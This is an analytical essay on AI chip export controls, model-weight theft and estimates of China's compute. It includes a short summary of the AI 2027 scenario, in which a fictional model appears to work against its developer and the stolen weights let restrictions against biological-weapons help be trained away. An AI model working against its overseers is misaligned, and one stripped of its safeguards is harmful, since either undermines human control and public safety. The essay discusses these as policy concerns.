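A country that wants to use the stolen model throughout its economy needs many more chips. With 100,000 chips, it could complete at most 6.5 million long tasks a day, which in China would be one for every 200 or so people. Anthropic alone probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

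Automated research needs even more chips, because they must run the AI researchers' experiments as well as the researchers themselves. Dean projects that in late 2027 a leading developer will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and only 6 per cent to run AI researchers, since any more researchers would have too few experiments to work on. A thief who divided 100,000 chips in the same way could run up to 90,000 researchers on 6,000 chips and would have 35,000 chips for their experiments. A developer with a million chips could have ten times as many researchers and ten times as many chips for experiments.

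Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one would help the thief most with routine work. If the smaller model had a tenth of the active parameters, 100 chips could run up to 15,000 copies of it. Distillation would help less with research, where the thief wants the best model available and experiments use most of the chips.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows the consequences of a theft month by month. In mid-2026, the fictional Chinese developer DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They could steal Agent-1 now, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to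 steal it. They decide to wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but it is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent and American companies together have 70. AI speeds up Chinese research tenfold and American research 25-fold. DeepCent is now two months behind, but that understates the gap because OpenBrain, at 25 times the normal pace, improves its methods as much in two months as it once would have in four years.

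*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its scenario, explains why the thief never quite catches up. Better AI gives a developer more researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on. The group modelled a workforce a thousand times larger, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, and found that progress sped up only 25-fold.

The group also thinks this advantage could end. It expects that China could be making large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls well and extends them to key equipment. If the decisive advances in AI come in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position. This caveat became more important in July 2025, when the group pushed back its median forecast for AI that can outdo the best human programmers by a year and a half.

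The scenario shows how theft could do serious damage even if the leader stays ahead, though it can't show that a real theft would go this way, because its numbers are assumptions. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve a new model that seems to be working against the company. OpenBrain's extra chips keep it ahead of DeepCent, but only by two months, so a pause could give DeepCent the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the scenario to illustrate that leaked weights can wipe out safety advantages.

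### How far repeated theft would shorten the lag

Suppose a rival's own models are always eight months behind the frontier, and it takes the rival two months to put a stolen model to use. If the rival steals the best model available, that model is two months behind when it enters service. It then falls another month behind every month, so after six months it is no better than what the rival can build itself.

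With one theft a year, the lag rises from two months to eight over the first half of each year, averaging five, and stays at eight for the second half, so the average for the whole year is 6.5 months. With a theft every three months, the lag rises only from two months to five before the next theft, for an average of 3.5 months.

This assumes that the stolen model doesn't help the thief's own research, which is probably wrong. The Cipher Brief warns that stolen internal models could help a rival build its next generation of models. Suppose instead that the thief improves the stolen model at half the leader's pace, as DeepCent does. The lag then grows by half a month every month and takes a year to return to eight months.

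| Time between thefts | Average lag if the stolen model doesn't help research | Average lag if the thief improves it at half the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 7.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 year | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |

After a single theft, a thief who could improve the model as fast as the leader does would stay two months behind indefinitely. So the more a stolen model helps with research, the more the outcome depends on whether the thief has the chips to use it for research.

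By the same arithmetic, chip controls would still add to the rival's lag after a theft. Suppose that, without any theft, the rival would be four months behind without the controls and eight months behind with them. If stolen models don't help research, the controls add 2.7 months with a theft every year, but only about five days with a theft every three months. If stolen models do help, and the controls halve the pace at which the thief can improve them, the controls add three months with yearly theft and about three weeks with quarterly theft. The controls would therefore keep most of their effect on the lag if thefts were occasional, but lose most of it if they were frequent.

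### Where the two policies replace each other

Chip controls and weight security looked like complements in the race between building and stealing, which counted only how long a rival waits to get a capability. The answer is different when we consider what the rival can do with that capability.

If the harm from theft depends on how many copies of the model the thief runs, it is roughly proportional to the number of thefts multiplied by the number of chips the thief has. Preventing one theft by a rival with a million chips stops it from running up to 15 million copies. If chip controls have already cut the rival to 100,000 chips, preventing the same theft stops at most 1.5 million. Weight security then prevents a tenth as much harm, so for this kind of harm the two policies are substitutes. A government that withholds chips effectively can tolerate somewhat worse security, and one that can't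 secure its companies' weights has more reason to withhold chips.

But controls that leave a rival further behind also make a stolen model useful for longer. Suppose again that the rival would be four months behind without chip controls and eight with them, and that stolen models don't help its research.

| | Without chip controls | With chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the thief can run | 15 million | 1.5 million |
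| Time the stolen model beats the thief's own | 2 months | 6 months |
| Copies × months gained from one theft | 30 million | 9 million |

The controls now reduce the value of a theft by 70 per cent instead of 90. They may hardly reduce it at all if the size of the improvement also matters. The stolen model enters service two months ahead of the thief's own models if there are no controls, and six months ahead if there are. Weighting each month of use by that lead gives a total of 30 million without controls and 27 million with them, so the larger lead nearly offsets the reduction in use.

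Whether chip controls make weight security more or less valuable depends on what the United States is trying to prevent. If it mainly fears that China will run huge numbers of AI workers, chip controls can partly substitute for weight security. But the controls make each theft a bigger setback if the main fear is losing the US lead in the best models.

### Harms that need few chips

Chip controls offer little protection against someone who needs only a few good results. Ord excludes this case from his argument, giving the example of information that would help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. Longer reasoning could even increase that danger by letting weaker models reach the necessary level on a few tasks.

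*Scaling inference* is more hopeful, and expects terrorist groups to lack the money or equipment to get much output from an expensive model. The earlier figures mostly support Ord's view. Eighteen chips, just enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K3, would cost about $720,000. Even at a tenth of the output in the table, they could finish more than 100 tasks a day, each using a million tokens. *Scaling inference* would be right only about tasks that needed vastly more than a million tokens of reasoning.

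In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that a cheap new model could give amateurs dangerous help with biological weapons. The model is of little use to terrorists while OpenBrain hosts it, because its restrictions are hard to bypass, but someone with the weights could train those restrictions away.

Finding software flaws is another task where a few successes can have a large effect, since an attacker can use one serious flaw against everyone who runs the program. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the company's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A thief with the same model could search for the same bugs and keep them secret. Defenders can run far more copies of the model, but they have to find and fix nearly every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one they missed.

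Against these harms, good weight security can give defenders time to make repairs, though perhaps not much. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Z.ai had released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 by about September 2026 and said it came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at identifying software vulnerabilities. Anyone with enough chips to run GLM-5.3 could then have much of that ability without stealing anything.

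## The view that denying chips does little or backfires

Aschenbrenner and Heim disagree about what stealing model weights would achieve, but both assume that withholding chips slows Chinese developers down. Some critics doubt that it does. They think the controls push Chinese engineers to get more out of fewer chips, give Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and at best delay the spread of AI. Others, including the chip company Nvidia, agree that chips matter but would sell China more of them, so that Chinese developers keep building on American hardware.

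### Doing more with fewer chips

The London foreign-policy institute Chatham House thinks Washington has mistaken chips for a permanent chokepoint. Developers can now also improve their models through better algorithms, better design and cheaper inference, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on artificial data. DeepSeek's H800 chips also exchanged data more slowly than the H100s sold elsewhere. Its engineers made up for this by changing how they split the work between chips, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

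Jin and colleagues looked for the same effect across Chinese research as a whole. After the October 2022 controls, China placed relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few weights. The timing is consistent with the controls causing this shift but doesn't prove that they did. ChatGPT was released within two months of the controls, and Chinese companies that wanted to catch up would have had reasons to look for efficient methods anyway.

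Training costs were also falling before Washington first restricted China's compute in October 2022, so scarcity doesn't explain the earlier drop. Abiri, who thinks the controls have had limited effect, cites an estimate that training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 by 2022.

A better method also helps whoever has more chips. If an American developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and both adopt a method that halves the compute a model needs, the American developer still has ten times as much. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American developers can copy them. Some tricks, such as DeepSeek's workaround for slow links between chips, are less useful to a developer with better hardware, but they only recover what the controls took away.

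An unchanged ratio doesn't mean an unchanged lag, though. Having a tenth of the compute means being 3.3 doublings short, and a rival makes up those doublings as methods improve and its stock of chips grows:

lag in years = doublings short ÷ doublings gained per year

The historical estimate is that new methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which is equivalent to 1.5 doublings of compute a year. Suppose each side's stock of chips also doubles every year and both sides get new methods at once.

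| Improvement in methods | Lag if the leader has 4 times the compute | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 doublings a year | 9.6 months | 15.9 months |
| 2 doublings a year | 8.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 3 doublings a year | 6.0 months | 10.0 months |

If chip controls widened the gap from fourfold to tenfold, they would add 6.3 months to the lag at the historical pace. To cancel that, scarcity would have to more than double the pace at which methods improve, to about 3.15 doublings a year, or lead Chinese developers to methods 2.5 times as efficient as the American ones, which they would have to keep secret. Neither Chatham House nor Jin and colleagues offer evidence of an effect nearly that large, though a smaller one would still offset some of what the controls achieve.

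Chatham House itself concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and the companies say this hurts them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department barred data centres outside the United States from renting significant computing power to Chinese customers without a licence. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent then told investors it might need longer to develop a future model, and that Alibaba said it could scale back its plans for data centres. Companies have an incentive to blame delays on outside causes, but executives who expected efficiency gains to make up for the lost compute also had good reason to say so. An analyst at the investment bank Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent chips from their larger rivals.

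### A captive market for Chinese chipmakers

Chip controls could also help Chinese chipmakers. A data centre that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gives the supplier money for research and customers who find faults in its products. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to one analyst's estimate in Kok and colleagues' article, so its rivals could still gain many sales. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made China's push for its own chips more urgent and better coordinated.

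China's push for technological self-reliance was under way before the controls. Its Five-Year Plans have made self-reliance a national priority since the 13th plan, which began in 2016. In February 2021, ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, was already complaining that Chinese state support for chipmakers was creating overcapacity and hurting foreign competitors. So the controls can have backfired in this way only if they sped up that push.

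The best evidence that export controls can spur innovation in the country they target comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared restricted goods with goods that had narrowly escaped the list. Affected Chinese firms imported far less of the restricted goods, raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and filed 41.3 per cent more patents. Their patents in related technologies rose by 65.1 per cent.

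This comparison is much better evidence of cause than the timing of government plans. But spending and patents measure effort, and a firm that can no longer buy a machine may need to do 50% more research just to make a worse one. The firms also had to replace a wide range of products, and few of these were as hard to make as an advanced AI chip.

At present, Chinese chipmakers are held back mainly by a shortage of factories, rather than by the lack of customers that the captive-market argument assumes. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of advanced chips, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. More demand won't produce many more chips while the factories are full. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but Washington also restricts the equipment they need to do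 so. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls have held back China's next generation of chips but have also increased Chinese investment and reduced American firms' market share.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still grow over those two years, by about a quarter if Nvidia's tripled. But China would be falling further behind in the number of chips it can make, even as its best chips improve.

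### Lost sales and the study of thirty chip companies

American chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so losing Chinese customers might weaken them. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an ITIF report, estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if the two countries stopped trading chips altogether. That would be far more drastic than the present controls, and the estimate covers the whole semiconductor industry. In the same model, mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, less than firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. The results therefore support the worry about American revenue more than the idea of a captive market for Chinese firms, at least in the first year.

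Abiri supports the backfire argument with a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls increased their research spending and patenting more than the rest. Abiri cites it between a list of ways Chinese firms adapted to the controls and a passage on how scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient, so a reader could easily conclude that the thirty companies were Chinese and that the controls had made them stronger.

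The original study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, covered the American and allied companies in a stock index. It used managers' statements to investors to identify which companies had been affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei or the 2022 controls. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each event, weighting every company equally so that the largest did not dominate the results.

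| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 restrictions | up about 30% | up about 30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 restrictions | up 21% | up 12% |
| Research spending after the 2022 controls | up 68% | up 27% |
| Patent filings after the 2022 controls | too early to measure | too early to measure |

So the study is evidence about the sellers of restricted technology, not about the Chinese firms that could no longer buy it. If anything, it weakens the case that the controls backfire, because the sellers did not cut their research when they lost Chinese customers. But it can't show that the controls helped them. The 2022 controls applied to chips for AI data centres, and CSIS suggests that the companies selling those chips could spend more because the AI boom had made them rich. They might have spent even more if they had kept their Chinese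 sales.

### Whether technology spreads in the end

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that export controls fail in the long run. The classic example, in their view, is Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution. Rival industries in America and continental Europe acquired both anyway. Del Sozzo and colleagues also see little evidence that a gap in chip performance would last.

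The measure of that gap multiplies each chip's top speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By this measure, Nvidia's best chip in 2025 was 23.6 times as powerful as the best one it could sell to China. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. Most of that narrowing came from a change in US policy, so it is not evidence that technology escapes controls. The measure also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model.

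Chatham House gives a more recent example, Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone of 2023, which it says American controls on 5G technology failed to prevent. But CEPA, another think tank, quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that the phone's chip was "years behind" American ones and that this proved the controls were working. Both views can be right, because the controls did not stop Huawei from making an advanced chip but may have delayed it and made it worse.

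Whether that counts as failure depends on how long the delay needs to last. Chip controls don't need to hold for as long as Britain tried to protect its textile machines. Aschenbrenner wants a year or two to make powerful systems safe. If those systems arrive soon, a gap that closes in the 2030s will have lasted long enough. The British example is much more worrying if they arrive later.

People who think technology always spreads may conclude that guarding model weights is futile as well. Abiri's evidence covers much more than chips, including a 2023 break-in at OpenAI that exposed details of its internal work and the fact that almost half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had done their first degrees in China. Contracts can stop researchers from disclosing particular secrets when they change jobs, but not from using what they have learned. This evidence is mostly a reason to expect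 methods, rather than weights, to spread.

Chatham House still supports restrictions. It would supplement chip controls with other measures, including limits on who may query advanced models and how much, and checks on cloud companies' customers. Query limits would not stop someone who had stolen the weights and could run the model on their own hardware. A government that relied less on chip controls and more on access controls would therefore have a greater need for weight security.

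### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales think the United States gains influence by being China's supplier. Nvidia's customers write their AI software with CUDA, the company's programming system, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers can buy good American chips, though not the best, they have less reason to switch. Huawei then loses sales that would have paid for better products.

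Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of this policy. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to a Senate committee in December, he wrote that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He doesn't ask for unlimited sales, and wrote in the same statement that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Huang put the value of China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025 and complained that it was effectively closed to American companies, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia therefore has a large financial reason to make this argument, whether or not it is right.

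Similar reasoning helped persuade the Trump administration to allow sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. Cabinet members had called for getting China "addicted" to American technology, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that selling "lagging" chips could take market share from Huawei, as Asianet Newsable's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm On Nvidia As China Rejects H200* reports. The formal rule followed in January. Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

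Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who says the president also judged the security risk to be low because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. This reason is hard to reconcile with the hope of creating dependence, since Chinese developers don't need Nvidia if they can get equally good systems from Huawei. One could reply that Huawei makes good chips but too few of them, and Del Sozzo and colleagues do rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best. But if Huawei makes too few chips, large sales of H200s would add a lot to China's compute, and the security risk would no longer be low.

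China's government saw what the Americans were trying to do. Within days of the announcement, Sacks said it was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the following July that very few H200s had reached China. Beijing later withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000, Kok and colleagues report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, but by November 2026 it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

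In February, Tang and Tran (2026) had predicted much of this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. They cited reports that Beijing was approving some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. They expected H200s to serve as a "temporary bridge" that would help Chinese developers train models while domestic factories grew. The United States would then give up some of its advantage in compute without slowing China's move to its own chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, predicted more bluntly that China would copy Nvidia's technology and try to put the company out of business, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

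Supporters of sales can fairly answer that their policy has barely been tested, because so few chips have reached China. Nvidia's large share of the Chinese market in 2025 also suggests that many companies there preferred its chips when they could get them. But supporters assumed that those companies would be free to choose, and so far they have not been.

China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility is Beijing's best reason to avoid becoming dependent. Tang and Tran make the related point that each new demand for monitoring as a condition of sale gives China another reason to prefer its own chips, and so shortens the period in which American suppliers have any influence.

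Beijing's refusals also weaken the claim that American controls created a captive market for Huawei. If China keeps American chips out even when Washington is willing to sell them, Huawei has a protected market with or without the controls. Beijing may be refusing the chips partly because of the earlier controls, but it was interested in self-reliance before they began. On this evidence, ending the controls would probably slow China's chipmakers less than Huang expects.

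### Guarding models while selling chips

If Chinese developers can buy plenty of chips, the United States has to protect its lead in some other way. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't work and having American developers secure their own systems. Stout argues that the company providing a model can stop misuse most cheaply, because it sees who opens accounts, how they pay and what they ask long before a regulator could. Huang's testimony supports open models but contains no such proposal and does not mention protecting the weights of closed ones.

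Monitoring user accounts helps against distillation, but not against a spy who copies the model's weights. To stop the spy, developers would need security good enough to keep out a leading state. Chip sales would make any security failure more harmful, because the thief could run more copies of the model.

Even perfect weight security would leave the rival free to train its own models. In the earlier example with invented rates of building and theft, good weight security gained 8 months against a rival under chip controls, but only 2.9 months against one with free access to chips. Selling only older chips would put the gain somewhere between the two. But a policy of selling chips and guarding models would still rely most on weight security in the situation where it gains the least time.

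## How much restricted computing power has reached Chinese developers

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers probably had access to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents of chips that they could not legally have imported, about half of their total compute. Smugglers had brought roughly a third of these chips into China, and Chinese companies were legally renting the rest in data centres abroad. These figures are rough, and the one for rented chips is little better than a guess.

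### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule limited how fast an exported chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15 per cent of the H200's calculating speed but very fast memory. The Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then allowed them again in July. By then China's government had doubts about the chip, and it restricted imports.

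*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates what Chinese customers bought from Nvidia under each set of rules.

| Period | Main chips on sale to China | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

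Sales by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, bring the total to just over 460,000, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable of the estimates, because the sellers publish accounts and most of the chips were models sold only in China.

H100-equivalents compare chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which matters most for training. This measure undervalues the H20, whose fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 for inference (running finished models). If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal purchases would total about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 2023 rules therefore restricted training much more than inference.

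### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H100 and H200 each do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so their TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's newer B300 is over the limit, with a TPP of about 54,000.

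An exporter may send China and Macau at most half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who rents the chips. The easier policy applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the Bureau still refuses by default.

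*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses Nvidia's past American sales to estimate that the volume cap would permit at most 787,000 to one million H200s. Demand exceeded that limit, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

The certification on supply could have been a tighter limit than the cap. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, and American customers were buying few of them, so IFP found only weak evidence that selling this stock would leave Americans short. But making new H200s would use the same scarce memory as Nvidia's better B200. IFP estimates that 100,000 new H200s would delay about 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained.

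Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived by July. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, which would equal about 89,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each, or about a tenth of what the cap allowed. The main barrier was the Chinese government, which took several months to let companies order H200s and then allowed orders only for particular institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

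### Smuggled chips

Researchers have to infer the amount of smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, and separately estimates how many banned chips dealers sell inside China. A smuggled chip is normally both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

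The chips missing in known cases are equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifically traces only $510 million worth there.

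The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Press investigations suggest that the other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That figure is for what Megaspeed may have bought, and an unknown part of it, if any, went to China.

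Those are allegations. The case of Hao Global, which ended in a plea deal, involved just 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from known cases, so it has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the 282,000 from known cases by a quarter gives 1.1 million. Epoch AI then lowers this to about 530,000 to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

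The dealer-based estimate is the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) multiplied by what each sells in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), plus an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. It comes to about 700,000. The combined estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk put the figure at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from an earlier simulation by the think tank CNAS and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers from the same simulation. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 jumped from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke, so another big indictment could easily move it again.

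### What trade records add

Customs records offer a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

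*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a much bigger gap. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China lists the country where a product was made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships the product to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia is counted as trade between the two only in China's records. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

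The firm's better evidence is the price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia. They cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in that year. If all of it were AI servers at the Supermicro price, it would amount to about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the trade could be legal, because licensed H200s also come from Taiwan through another country, the United States.

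SemiAnalysis concludes from private data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. How much compute that is depends on the chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. Those B200s would have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. Both totals are well above Epoch AI's median. The SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year of smuggling, which may explain part of the difference, but outsiders can't check its data.

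### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train a model in Malaysia on chips that were illegal to ship to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling remote access to a computer was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

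ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with known projects, the biggest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It then added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

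Another attempt, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, narrowed the figure only to between 670,000 and 9 million. The top of that range counts all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent, so it's a ceiling rather than a serious estimate of what China uses. The American government may not know either. When the Bureau finally restricted these rentals, it did not say how much compute they involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

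Rented chips are probably useful for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the time data takes to travel between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other, which they can do as fast in Johor as anywhere. China's own limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out. Tencent's warning that the November rule might delay a future model suggests that it was counting on rented chips for more than inference.

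### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied chips of their own with the computing power of about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of that computing power. The other companies' chip counts overstate their contribution. For example, Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, which together are about as fast as 70,500 H100s.

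Many of these Chinese chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, showed processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Some of China's domestic supply therefore depends on parts that got past the export controls.

The scarcest part in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

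| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

These 1.5 million chips are worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts the share at 4 per cent, using assumptions it describes as generous to Huawei.

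Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, but Nvidia's are improving too. Huawei's partner SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, and American controls on chipmaking equipment make that hard to change. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's supply of that memory in 2028, its output would still reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

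Memory also affects how much difference H200 sales would make. IFP said the maximum sales would give Chinese developers about four times the compute that China could make for itself in 2026. If those sales were a million H200s, domestic production would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, far below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei alone. The lower figure is close to 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, though, so the disagreement may be mostly about how much Huawei can do with foreign or slower memory. A million H200s would roughly double China's new supply on Epoch AI's figures, but multiply it by about five on IFP's.

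### China's total compared with America's

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

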